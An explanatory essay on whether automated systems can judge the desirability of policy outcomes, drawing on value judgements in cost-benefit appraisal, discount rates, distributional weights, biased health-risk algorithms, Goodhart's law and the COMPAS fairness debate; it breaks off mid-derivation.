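# Can automated systems judge whether a policy outcome is desirable? Human judgement in policy analysis

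## Optimising an objective and judging an outcome

Policy analysis means comparing the courses of action open to a public body by forecasting and assessing their effects. A transport ministry does this when it chooses between a bypass and a bus lane, as does a health service when it decides which drugs to pay for. Computers have long handled the arithmetic. More recently, analysts have begun to use language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. These can help with far more of the job than arithmetic, which raises the questions of whether a machine could also judge which outcome is better and whether anyone should let it.

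### The steps of a policy analysis

Textbooks mostly agree on the steps of policy analysis. The analyst defines the problem, chooses criteria, lists the options, forecasts the effects of each, compares them and recommends one. *PPA 670 Policy Analysis*, a university course page, sets seven published versions side by side, and the order of the steps varies a good deal. Patton and Sawicki set the criteria before looking for options. Stokey and Zeckhauser start from objectives but leave the criteria for measuring success until after the forecasts. In *Bardach's Eightfold Path*, a summary of Eugene Bardach's practical guide, the criteria come between the options and the forecasts.

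Fixing the criteria early makes it harder for an analyst to bend them to suit a favourite option, but an analyst who fixes them late may have noticed an effect of the options that nobody thought to list. The criteria can also conflict. The course page names cost and benefit, effectiveness, equity, legality, administrative ease and political acceptability, and a cheap option may well be unfair. Somebody has to decide how much each criterion counts, and Imperial makes that weighting a separate step in *PLS 505*, a set of lecture notes on policy analysis.

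Language models now assist with most of this. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, treat policymaking as information processing and divide it into collection, interpretation, synthesis and drafting. In collection, a model helps to define the problem and find options by searching more parliamentary debates, existing policies and citizens' submissions than a team could read. In interpretation, it compares and analyses that material to inform the forecasts. In synthesis, it draws patterns from many documents into a first overall view for experts to question, which informs the comparison of options. In drafting, it helps write the recommendation, and Fourie and colleagues think models are perhaps most capable at this.

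Progress on that last step has been quick. In *The End of the Policy Analyst?*, Safaei and Longo had retired senior public servants judge briefing notes written by machines, by humans, and by machines with human editing. The tools of the time could not produce a useful briefing unaided, though the judges thought the output might supplement an analyst's work. *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026) describes a later test in which three language models wrote recommendations from the evidence in reports, and subject experts rated most of the recommendations as actionable. Those models, which included GPT-4o, are already well behind current ones.

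*InterveneBench* (2026) includes a forecasting task in which a model receives a policy's name, type, region and aim, proposes one or two hypotheses about its effects, and explains the mechanism and the expected direction. The model then picks a statistical method for checking them, such as comparing the change in places that adopted the policy with the change in places that did not. Working out how to find a policy's effects is a large part of forecasting, but a sound study design does not guarantee a correct forecast.

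The four functions do not include choosing the criteria. But Fourie and colleagues also assume that no part of information processing is neutral, so the models can still influence that choice. A model that selects submissions for a summary affects how the problem is defined. A rating of "actionable" means that an agency could carry out the recommendation, not that it should want the result.

### A hospital that maximises health

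Let X be the set of available options, and let U be the policy's stated objective, a function that gives each option a score to be maximised. Optimising means finding an option x̂ in X such that U(x̂) ≥ U(x) for every other x in X. Judging the outcome also means asking whether U was the right function and whether x̂ is acceptable. The search does not settle either question, because it would return the same x̂ whether or not U was worth maximising.

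In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 hours of specialist time and is instructed to produce as many years of healthy life as it can. Ten seriously ill patients need 50 hours each and would gain two years each. Two hundred mildly ill patients need five hours each and would gain half a year each. If the hospital treats s of the seriously ill and m of the mildly ill, the total gain in years of healthy life is U = 2s + 0.5m, subject to 50s + 5m ≤ 1,000. Each hour yields 0.1 of a year if spent on the mildly ill and 0.04 if spent on the seriously ill, so the plan that maximises U gives every hour to the mildly ill.

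| Plan | Seriously ill patients treated | Mildly ill patients treated | Hours used | Years of healthy life gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 200 | 1,000 | 100 |
| B | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 70 |

Plan A has the highest total by 30 years, and more computing power would not change that. Most people would still object to a hospital that turns away all ten of its sickest patients. Nobody told the program whether it could raise the total this way, and an optimiser treats anything not ruled out as permitted.

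The managers could count a year gained by a seriously ill patient as worth more than a year gained by anyone else. At any weight above 2.5, plan B scores higher. Or they could keep the formula and add a rule that all ten must receive treatment, which also produces plan B. Adding the weight implies that U measured the wrong thing, whereas adding the rule implies that U may be a good measure of health but that some ways of increasing it are off limits. If a new drug doubled what the mildly ill stood to gain, a hospital using a weight of three would go back to turning the sickest away, while a hospital with the rule would still treat them.

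Evaluation involves more than optimising a better function. Once the managers have settled on the repaired objective, a machine can maximise it. But they arrived at it by looking at plan A and finding it unacceptable, a judgement they could not have derived from the original U, by which plan B is simply a loss of 30 years. They could write a further function that scores objectives and have a machine search for the best one, but someone could then ask whether that function was right. However many functions they add, the final standard still comes from outside the search.

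The managers made a value judgement, which is a judgement about which ends to pursue, which means are acceptable, or how to balance conflicting considerations. The hospital needs all three. Better health is an end, abandoning the sickest is a means, and choosing between 100 years and 70 with nobody abandoned requires balancing one against the other. Such judgements concern particular actions in particular circumstances, so a general principle rarely settles them alone. For example, a field hospital overwhelmed by casualties might defensibly adopt something close to plan A.

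### Facts, values and premises

More data would not have settled the managers' dispute with the objectors. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, complained that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* gives the usual reading, that nobody can deduce a moral conclusion from premises that contain no moral words. "Plan A yields 100 years and plan B yields 70" does not entail "the hospital ought to adopt plan A". The inference needs another premise, for instance that the hospital ought to adopt whichever plan yields the most years, and the objectors dispute that premise.

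Hume's point does not prove that moral judgements express emotions and are not really true or false, though many philosophers think it supports that view. "Every patient's life matters equally" could be true without following from any measurement. Neither a health minister nor a computer can deduce an "ought" from a forecast alone. Both need a value premise, and Hume's argument leaves open where each might get one.

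Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, made this division part of the study of government. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947) he analysed decisions into the premises behind them. Simonsen (1994) explains in *Herbert A. Simon*, a lecture note on the book, that factual premises come from knowledge of the organisation and its surroundings, while value premises comprise goals and moral and legal constraints. The foreman of a public park, for example, works with facts about budgets, work methods and unit costs, and with values in the form of standards of appearance, cleanliness and usefulness for recreation. Simon counted every "ought" as a value and every "is" as a fact, regardless of how certain people were of it, so even a shaky forecast of next year's waiting list is a factual premise.

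Optimising fits this scheme. Simon called behaviour "substantively rational" when it suits given goals within given conditions and constraints, so the goals are an input. He doubted that real administrators could manage this. Simonsen reports that Simon thought they know the consequences of their choices only in fragments, think of few of the possible options, and can only imperfectly anticipate how they will value future consequences. Fast search helps them find more options, and better models may help them predict consequences. It is less clear that either helps them anticipate how they will value the results. The hospital had this problem because whoever wrote U had not pictured a hospital with no seriously ill patients.

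Scholars disagree about how clean the division is. Simon conceded that sorting a decision into means and ends does not fully separate its factual elements from its value elements. Ryan (2022), in *Some effects of the binary view*, objects to how Simon analysed the statement "Alternative A is good". Simon split it into a factual claim, that A will lead to maximum profit, and an ethical one, that maximising profit is good, and he held that science cannot assess the ethical one. Ryan argues that this allows one level of reasons and then stops arbitrarily, since anyone may ask why maximising profit is good. Simon later took a less abrupt position, writing in 1983 that reason can start only once it has a set of "should's" and a set of "is's", and that attempts to justify these by logic lead back to others of the same kind (quoted in Spender, 2024, *Simon and Knight*).

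Such a regress still allows much argument along the way. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, Putnam (2004) argues that people can reason about ends as well as means, and rejects the economist Lionel Robbins's view that where values are in question "there is no room for argument". If Putnam is right, some of a machine's value premises can be better supported than others, and a machine might in principle be good or bad at telling which. If Robbins was right, we could ask only that those premises match the values of some person or group.

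### What "the machine evaluates" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three activities, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

Judging often means scoring against a standard that someone has supplied, though the standard may be vague and applying it may take skill. The hospital's program does this when it gives plan A 100 and plan B 70. So does a language model when it marks a draft recommendation for relevance and coherence, as models did alongside human judges in the study of report-based recommendations.

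It can also mean predicting what people would say. *Agora* (2026) describes a tool for teaching people to find consensus. A model uses the transcript of an interview with a participant to predict, on a scale from 0 to 100, how far that person would agree with a given policy recommendation. It also gives its level of confidence and explains the prediction from the person's experiences and beliefs. The output is a forecast of the person's opinion rather than a judgement of the policy. In Simon's terms it is a factual premise, even though it concerns somebody's values.

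In the remaining sense, the machine would judge for itself whether an outcome is desirable, and could conclude that the standard it had been given was a bad one. Fourie and colleagues liken a language model to a calculator that performs its function without any understanding, except that it returns plausible text instead of a correct number. They would presumably deny that language models judge in this sense at all, though others are less sure.

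"Plan B is better" could be a score, a prediction or a judgement, and the wording does not show which. The three differ in what would make them wrong. A score is wrong if the machine misapplied the standard, and a prediction is wrong if the people in question turn out to disagree. A judgement is wrong if plan B is not in fact better, and there is no answer key to check that against. Predicting is especially hard to distinguish from judging in language models, because they learn from what people have written, including many opinions about what is good.

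### Ability, quality and entitlement

Whether a machine can judge depends partly on what judging is, and on whether anything a machine does goes beyond scoring and predicting. How well it judges is a separate and largely empirical question. Researchers can examine, for instance, whether its verdicts are consistent, whether they shift with irrelevant changes of wording, and whether they withstand the objections thoughtful people would raise. Much of this work doesn't require first deciding whether the verdicts are judgements in the full sense.

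Being entitled to make a judgement is also different from being able to make it well. A visiting economist might understand the hospital's choice better than its board does, but would still have no right to impose plan B. The board has that right, even though it may use it badly. The difference is legitimacy, which gives a decision a claim to be accepted even by people who disagree with it, and which skill alone does not confer. Some ethicists therefore want value judgements in public decisions to stay under human oversight, however capable the systems become. The worry about entitlement would remain even if machines were proved unable to judge. The hospital's program made no judgement, but if the managers had carried out plan A without reviewing it, ten patients would have gone untreated without anyone having decided that this was acceptable.

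## How value judgements enter the objective

The hospital's managers could state their objective in one unit, years of healthy life. Most public projects have more mixed effects. A new railway costs money, shortens journeys, disturbs a wood and prevents a few deaths on the roads, and it does all this over decades. Economists usually convert such effects into money and add them up as a net present value:

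NPV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, Σ sums over the years of the project's life, and r is the discount rate, which gives later benefits less weight. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the manual that UK departments must follow when they propose significant spending, calls the total "net present social value" and uses it to make a first ranking of the options.

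A computer can apply the formula to thousands of options, but someone first has to decide whose benefits belong in B, which effects to include, what each is worth in pounds, whether a pound counts equally for everyone, and how large r should be.

### Whose welfare and which effects

The Green Book counts effects only on UK residents, with a few exceptions, such as service personnel posted overseas and countries that receive British aid. It leaves out visitors and people who may settle in the country later. If a dam in Northern Ireland dried up a river across the border, the loss to Irish farmers would, on a strict reading, be left out of the calculation. Whether to include it is a value judgement that facts about the river cannot settle.

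American officials have argued over the same boundary. Circular A-4 is the US government's guidance to federal agencies on analysing regulations. The Sabin Center's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4* notes that a 2023 revision explained when agencies could count effects on the rest of the world. The economist Blomquist thought the main analysis should cover only citizens and residents within US borders. He allowed that Americans might pay something to have global benefits counted if that made international agreements more likely. But this still values foreigners' welfare only for what it brings Americans, and anyone who thinks foreigners matter in their own right will reject that starting point.

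Analysts also choose which effects to price. HM Treasury asks them to put a value in pounds on whatever they can, to count what they cannot price (the number of species a project harms, for example), and to describe the rest in words. It considers effects on national security generally impossible to price. Many of the quantities analysts measure are only proxies for what matters, which causes problems when someone maximises them.

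HM Treasury tells departments to reach a "balanced judgement", and not to reject a project merely because its ratio of benefits to costs falls below some threshold, so that priced effects don't crowd out the others. This helps, but departments still have to weigh a written description of a wetland against a figure in millions. One way to make the comparison fairer is to work out a switching value, the value at which the decision would change. If a scheme costs £40m and its priced benefits come to £32m, the wetland it protects would have to be worth £8m for the scheme to break even. Departments still have to make a value judgement, but now about the specific question of whether the wetland is worth £8m.

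### Prices for things nobody sells

HM Treasury's Green Book starts from market prices where they exist. Some goods, such as clean rivers and quiet, have no market price, so analysts infer their value from how people spend money and time. They compare house prices near parks with prices further away, or add up the time and fares that people spend to reach a free beach. If they can't infer a value this way, they ask people what they would pay, which HM Treasury considers less reliable because the answers are often biased or inconsistent.

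All these methods infer value from willingness to pay, and a rich household can pay more for quiet than a poor one. An analyst who doesn't adjust the prices for income will tend to find quiet more valuable in rich districts. A newer method avoids this by relating people's circumstances to how they rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, but analysts who use it must assume that life satisfaction is what policy should promote.

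Deaths need a price too, or the formula gives safety no value. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which HM Treasury calls the value of a prevented fatality, to price small changes in risk. As an invented example, suppose 100,000 people would each pay £20 to cut their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay £2m for one fewer expected death, so the value of a statistical life is £2m. This does not mean that anyone in the group has agreed to die for £2m. HM Treasury does not intend its own figure to be used for emergencies or rescues.

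Even a flawless survey of what people would pay to reduce risk leaves value judgements to make. Richer people would generally pay more for the same reduction in risk, so a government that used each group's own figure would spend more on protecting the rich. HM Treasury instead uses an average from a representative sample, which values everyone's safety equally. Analysts must also choose between counting deaths and counting years of life, for which the Green Book has a separate monetary value. A measure that saves ten people with five years left to live prevents more deaths than one that saves three people with forty years left, but it gains 50 years of life rather than 120.

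The value judgement in the carbon price used in UK appraisals is a political target. Appraisals price a tonne of emissions at the cost of cutting emissions enough to meet the country's own targets, rather than by the damage the tonne does. If Parliament tightened the targets, the price would rise even if the scientific evidence on climate had not changed.

### What a pound is worth to different people

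The net present value adds up pounds regardless of who receives them. If a policy takes £100 from a cleaner and gives it to a surgeon, the cost and the benefit cancel out. Economists who object to this start from a social welfare function, which adds up wellbeing instead of money:

W = Σ u(cᵢ), where u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η)

Here cᵢ is the income of person i, and u converts income into wellbeing. (When η = 1, u is the logarithm of c.) The number η, the Greek letter eta, sets how fast an extra pound loses value as a person gets richer. One more pound adds c^(−η) to wellbeing. Dividing that by the same quantity for someone on a reference income gives the distributional weight, a number that makes a pound of benefit count for more or less according to who receives it:

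weight = (reference income / recipient's income)^η

With η = 1, a pound to someone on half the reference income counts double. With η = 0, every pound counts the same, so the result is the unweighted sum.

Suppose two policies cost the same. Policy A gives £1,000 to each of 1,000 households on £60,000 a year. Policy B gives £600 to each of 1,000 households on £15,000. The reference income is £30,000.

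| η | Weighted benefit of A | Weighted benefit of B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £1.00m | £0.60m | A |
| 0.37 | £0.77m | £0.77m | About equal |
| 1 | £0.50m | £1.20m | B |
| 1.3 | £0.41m | £1.48m | B |

A's total is £1.0m × 0.5^η and B's is £0.6m × 2^η. The two are equal when 4^η = 1/0.6, which gives an η of about 0.37, and B ranks higher at any value above that. The February 2026 edition of the Green Book sets η at 1.3, so B ranks higher under its guidance.

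Defenders of unweighted sums argue that if a policy creates more pounds than it costs, the winners could in principle compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Many economists add that taxes and benefits help the poor more efficiently than choosing where to build a bypass does. But the compensation is usually hypothetical, so it doesn't help the households on £15,000. Blomquist's objection to weights is more practical. Data on small groups are limited, and a single weighted total can hide how much of a policy's score comes from the size of its benefits and how much from who gets them. He would therefore use weighted estimates to supplement unweighted ones.

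HM Treasury's position is similar, since analysts who apply weights must also show the unweighted result. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report that the Treasury commissioned, Freeman and Groom (2026) say that departments use weights inconsistently. They want government appraisals to use weights routinely.

Whether setting η at 1.3 is a factual claim or a value judgement depends on what η measures. HM Treasury presents the figure as an estimate, from international evidence, of how fast extra income loses value. Freeman and Groom describe η as a measure of aversion to inequality, and would set it at 1.25. Researchers can try to measure how much satisfaction extra income brings at different income levels, but using the results to set the weights requires the value judgement that a government should maximise total satisfaction however it is spread. Someone who thinks the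 worst off have a special claim will want a higher η than the evidence on satisfaction supports, and no survey of satisfaction could prove them wrong.

Even the reference income can decide whether a policy is worth having, if analysts weight the benefits but not the costs. With η = 1 and a cost of £0.6m, policy A fails at a reference income of £30,000 but passes at £40,000, where its weighted benefit is £0.67m. The reference income does not affect whether A or B ranks higher, because changing it scales both totals equally. Freeman and Groom ask for more thought about whether the reference should be the mean or the median.

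### What a distant benefit is worth today

When a policy's benefits arrive late, the choice of discount rate alone can determine the result. At a constant annual rate r, £1m due in 50 years is worth £1m / (1 + r)⁵⁰ today.

| Discount rate | Value today of £1m due in 50 years | An official use of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | £475,000 | UK guidance of February 2026, for health |
| 2% | £372,000 | US circular of 2023 |
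| 3% | £228,000 | UK headline rate since autumn 2026 |
| 3.5% | £179,000 | UK headline rate before that |
| 7% | £34,000 | US circular of 2003, for investment |

HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance behind the old British rate, builds it from four numbers:

r = δ + μg + L

Pure time preference, δ, is a preference for having benefits sooner simply because they are sooner, and HM Treasury set it at 0.5%. It expected consumption per person to grow by 2% a year, g, and set μ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer, at 1. It also included a 1% allowance, L, for catastrophes and other risks that appraisals normally leave out. Adding δ, L and μg gives 3.5%. The health rate omitted μg, on the reasoning that an extra year of life does not lose value as incomes rise.

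Growth can be forecast, but choosing δ, the rate of pure time preference, is largely an ethical matter. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change, concluded that pure time preference was not ethically defensible when a project irreversibly takes significant wealth from future people. HM Treasury responded by requiring a second calculation without δ for projects that last more than 50 years. Removing δ raised the value of £1m due in 50 years from £197,000 to £248,000 under the Treasury's full schedule, in which the discount rate falls after year 30. Freeman and Groom, who kept δ at 0.5%, report that some approaches to welfare set it at zero and others set it higher, and that good evidence of what society prefers is scarce.

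μ is the same parameter as η, applied between generations instead of between households alive today. Yet in February 2026 HM Treasury was using 1 for discounting and 1.3 for distributional weights. Had it used 1.3 for both, the discount rate would have been 4.1% and the £1m would have been worth £134,000 instead of £179,000. Someone who chose 1.3 out of concern for the poor might not expect it to reduce the weight on the future, but it does because the formula assumes that future people will be richer. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25 for both.

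They also cut expected growth to 1.5% and subtracted half a percentage point for the chance of rare economic disasters, which gave 1.875%. After comparing this with bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidelines, they settled on 2%, then added one percentage point for the typical risk of a public project. The government adopted the resulting 3% in its autumn 2026 Budget. It accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part (University of York, 2026).

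One of the 23 would drop the second calculation, which leaves out δ. Freeman and Groom argue that a present value should reflect the Treasury's single best view of social welfare, and that analysts should show the undiscounted benefits over time so people can discuss fairness between generations separately. Their approach is more consistent, but decision makers would no longer see how much of a result depends on δ.

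In the United States, discount rates have changed with the presidency. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 used 3% for effects on consumption and 7% for effects on investment, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. Agencies were also asked to describe how effects fell on different groups. The Biden administration's 2023 revision replaced the two rates with 2% and allowed agencies to use distributional weights. According to a summary carried by the American Economic Association, the new rate gradually falls to 1.1% for effects in the 2160s.

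Experts disagreed about these changes. A group of distinguished economists thought the new approach to discounting would substantially improve American analysis. But *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) finds that the nine official reviewers mostly thought central parts of the changes on discounting, distribution and scope were ill-advised. Agencies began applying the revision to proposed rules in March 2024. The Trump administration withdrew it in February 2025 and restored the 2003 text, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records. In under a year, the present value of a million dollars due in 50 years thus went from $372,000 back to $228,000 or $34,000, without any new forecast of the 2070s to explain the difference.

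### How much evidence is enough

All these choices concern what to do with a forecast. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that values also enter the forecast itself. Evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner pointed out that statisticians make the same kind of decision whenever they choose a significance level, which sets the risk of error they will accept.

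Suppose an official must decide whether to issue a flood warning, and missing a flood is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm. If p is the probability of a flood, staying silent has an expected loss of 9p and warning has an expected loss of 1 − p. Warning is therefore better when 9p > 1 − p, or when p is above 10%. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%. An official who announces "no flood expected" when p is 20% has therefore taken a position on how flooded houses compare with needless evacuations, perhaps without noticing.

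The Green Book's guidance on employment contains a value judgement. Under the Green Book, analysts should generally assume that every job a project creates goes to someone who leaves another job, so national employment does not rise. To assume otherwise, they need compelling evidence and the approval of their organisation's chief economist. This high bar makes sense if wrongly crediting projects with new jobs does more harm than wrongly denying them credit, and what counts as harm is partly a question of values.

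Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report probabilities and let others act on them, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. The same probability that the batch is safe might justify giving it to pet monkeys but not to children, so no single verdict can suit both the vet and the doctor, though both can use the same probability. On this view, the flood forecaster should report the 20% probability and leave the decision to the mayor, who has to weigh the drawbacks of an evacuation.

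Rudner had anticipated this argument. He wrote that reporting a probability of 20% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 20%, which again requires deciding that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis any more than they should accept others, though he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also conceded that real science looks nothing like his account of it, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations without attaching a probability.

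Jeffrey's position is probably logically defensible, because being 20% confident of something is different from accepting a claim about one's own confidence. This defence is harder to apply to giving advice. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2022) grants that critics were right about Rudner's original argument, but revives his conclusion for advisers, based on the form in which they must communicate results and on how public decisions differ from private ones. A hydrologist may privately think only that the chance of a flood is between 10% and 30%. If the ministry's form has room for just one number, she has to choose it, and the harm from choosing too low differs in kind from the harm from choosing too high. The philosopher Isaac Levi objected to Rudner that only decisions about how to act require values, whereas a scientist as such only decides what to believe. His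 objection does not help the hydrologist much, because she is deciding how to act when she fills in the form.

Values may enter even earlier. *Science, Values, and the Priority of Evidence* argues that scientists already weigh the consequences of error when they formulate the evidence. Suppose the hydrologist's records include one enormous flood that may be a clerical mistake. Her estimate of p will be higher if she keeps the reading than if she discards it. She could put a probability on the mistake, but that probability would rest on further judgements of the same sort, and she'll run out of time before she has quantified them all. Jeffrey's advice is still good, because reporting 20% leaves the largest value judgement to the mayor. Those left to the hydrologist are mostly smaller, though harder to see.

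### Machines for the facts, people for the values

Jeffrey held that scientists should supply probabilities and leave value judgements to decision-makers. In one respect, this division suits machines better than scientists. A human forecaster cannot prepare separate advice for every doctor and vet, but a program can produce thousands of probabilities and combine each with the user's own view of how bad a mistake would be.

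The people who train a forecasting model usually have to choose a penalty for its errors. Suppose the model must give one figure for tomorrow's river level. If each centimetre too low is as bad as each centimetre too high, the best forecast is the median, the level the river is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. If each centimetre too low is nine times as bad as each centimetre too high, the best forecast is the level the river has a 90% chance of staying below. An engineer who accepts the software's default penalty has decided how bad each kind of error is without consulting the officials who will use the forecast. Having the model give a probability for each possible level avoids this problem, though someone still has to decide what to forecast and which data to trust.

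Leaving the value judgements to people is also harder than it sounds, because these judgements are spread among the definition of a resident, the averaging of a survey, the carbon price, and the discounting parameters η and δ. Officials often fixed these years ago. A minister who reserves all the value judgements for herself but accepts the standard parameters has made fewer of them than she thinks. Asking the public for its values would not avoid the problem unless someone first worked out which of these choices to ask about.

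Machines could help with that by calculating switching values for the value judgements as well as for the costs. In the example of the two households, the ranking flips at an η of about 0.37, so people need only agree that η is above 0.37, not whether it is 1.25 or 1.3. Many people who could not name a figure would accept that. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) takes a similarly modest approach to proposals for governing AI. Its framework scores how much each proposal emphasises different aims, but does not assess whether the proposal is desirable. It sets out the choice of aims, the scoring rules and the weights so that users can compare these with their own priorities. Tools like these can vary only the assumptions that someone has thought to list, so an analyst who never considered the Irish farmers would not find a switching value for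 them.

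## What goes wrong when the objective is optimised

An optimiser needs an objective U, a set A of permitted actions, and a model of the world that forecasts the outcome M(a) of each action a. It returns the action in A with the highest value of U(M(a)). A better optimiser finds that action faster, or finds it among more candidates.

If M is wrong, the recommendation may be bad, but this is a factual error that better data can expose. Other failures can occur even if the forecast is perfect. U may measure something other than what its author cares about, A may contain an action the author would have ruled out, or the author may want two things that no action can deliver together.

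### When a proxy comes apart from the goal

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to predict who will need the most care. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used tool at a large academic hospital. The researchers had the patients' later health records as well as the tool's inputs, objective and scores, which outsiders can rarely see in commercial software. Their main sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The tool used one year's insurance claims to score each patient's risk for the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients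 above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

Although the tool did not use race as an input, Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of the patients whom the hospital automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

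The gap came from the objective, which was to predict how much each patient would cost. The software did this well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues point to difficulties with transport, work and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. Because the health system spent less on equally sick Black patients, an accurate forecast of spending would underrate their illness, and making it more accurate would not have helped.

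Cost was a plausible choice of proxy because sicker people generally cost more, insurers record costs carefully, and the programme was partly meant to save money. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that it would have passed a conventional validity check. Obermeyer and colleagues tested the choice by training three new models on the same data, each to predict a different outcome, and examining the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

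| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three models is better than the others at finding what it was trained to find. Choosing between them means deciding what the programme is for. That is a value judgement, though the original developers may have thought it was a technical detail.

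The hospital's doctors had the final say on enrolment, but their decisions only slightly raised the share of Black patients. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, against 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. Changing the objective had a much larger effect. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the algorithm to predict a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

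Goodhart's law describes the general danger. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once an authority relies on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The usual explanation for why optimising a measure goes wrong is that people change their behaviour. A school judged by exam results drills its pupils for exams, and the results become a worse measure of their education. The problem with the health software was different, since no patient was trying to raise a score. Cost already failed to match need, so relying on the score meant less future care for patients on whom less had been spent in the past.

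Searching harder can also widen the gap between proxy and goal, even if nobody reacts to the proxy. Suppose an agency ranks projects by a proxy equal to their true value plus an independent error, and that value and error each follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest-scoring of 10 projects will score 2.2 and be worth 1.1, while the highest-scoring of 1,000 will score 4.6 and be worth 2.3. The agency still gains from the wider search, but the gap between score and value doubles. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme successes, a wide enough search will mostly find projects with inflated scores, and the gain can disappear.

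### Means that nobody thought to forbid

In *Why Value Judgements Should Not Be Automated*, submitted as evidence to a British committee on standards in public life, Nyrup, Whittlestone and Cave imagine a police force deciding where to send its officers. The force asks a system to find the parts of the city where policing will lead to the most successful prosecutions. Fraud is harder to detect and prosecute than street crime, so the system may direct officers away from it.

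In an invented police force of 100 officers, each officer working on street crime secures four successful prosecutions a year and each one working on fraud secures one. The force secures 340 a year with 20 officers on fraud and 400 with none. Each officer moved from fraud to street crime adds three prosecutions, even the last, so the optimiser closes the fraud squad instead of trimming it. Simple objectives often produce all-or-nothing answers, like this one and plan A in the invented example of the hospital with 1,000 specialist hours.

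Successful prosecutions could be called another bad proxy, in this case for public safety, but the plan might be objectionable even if the force had measured safety perfectly. Fraud victims arguably have a claim to some protection even when the same officers could do more good elsewhere.

The force might not notice what it had done, because the system outputs a list of places to patrol, with no instruction to stop investigating fraud. Nyrup and colleagues therefore ask for "value explainability", an account of the value judgements that a decision relies on. They distinguish this from causal explainability, which would cover questions such as why litter on a street helps to predict crime there. They also argue that causal explanations become irrelevant if an agency states all its value judgements and confirms that the system respects them. This seems too strong, because a force could check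 that this year's plan leaves enough officers on fraud but, without some idea of how the system works, would have little reason to expect the same of next year's.

### Two kinds of fairness that cannot both be had

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), published by the news organisation ProPublica, compares the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. The tool's predictions were correct for 59% of white defendants and 63% of Black defendants, but its errors differed by race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have been rated low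 risk.

Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same for both groups because about the same share of people who received one in each group later reoffended. In a rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores and colleagues concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown racial bias.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool that satisfies Northpointe's standard must generally fail ProPublica's. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders rated low risk, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk. Then:

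FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

To see why, we can start with a group of n people, of whom np reoffend. The tool correctly rates np(1 − FNR) of these reoffenders high risk. For each correct high-risk rating there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of people wrongly rated high risk, and dividing that number by the n(1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

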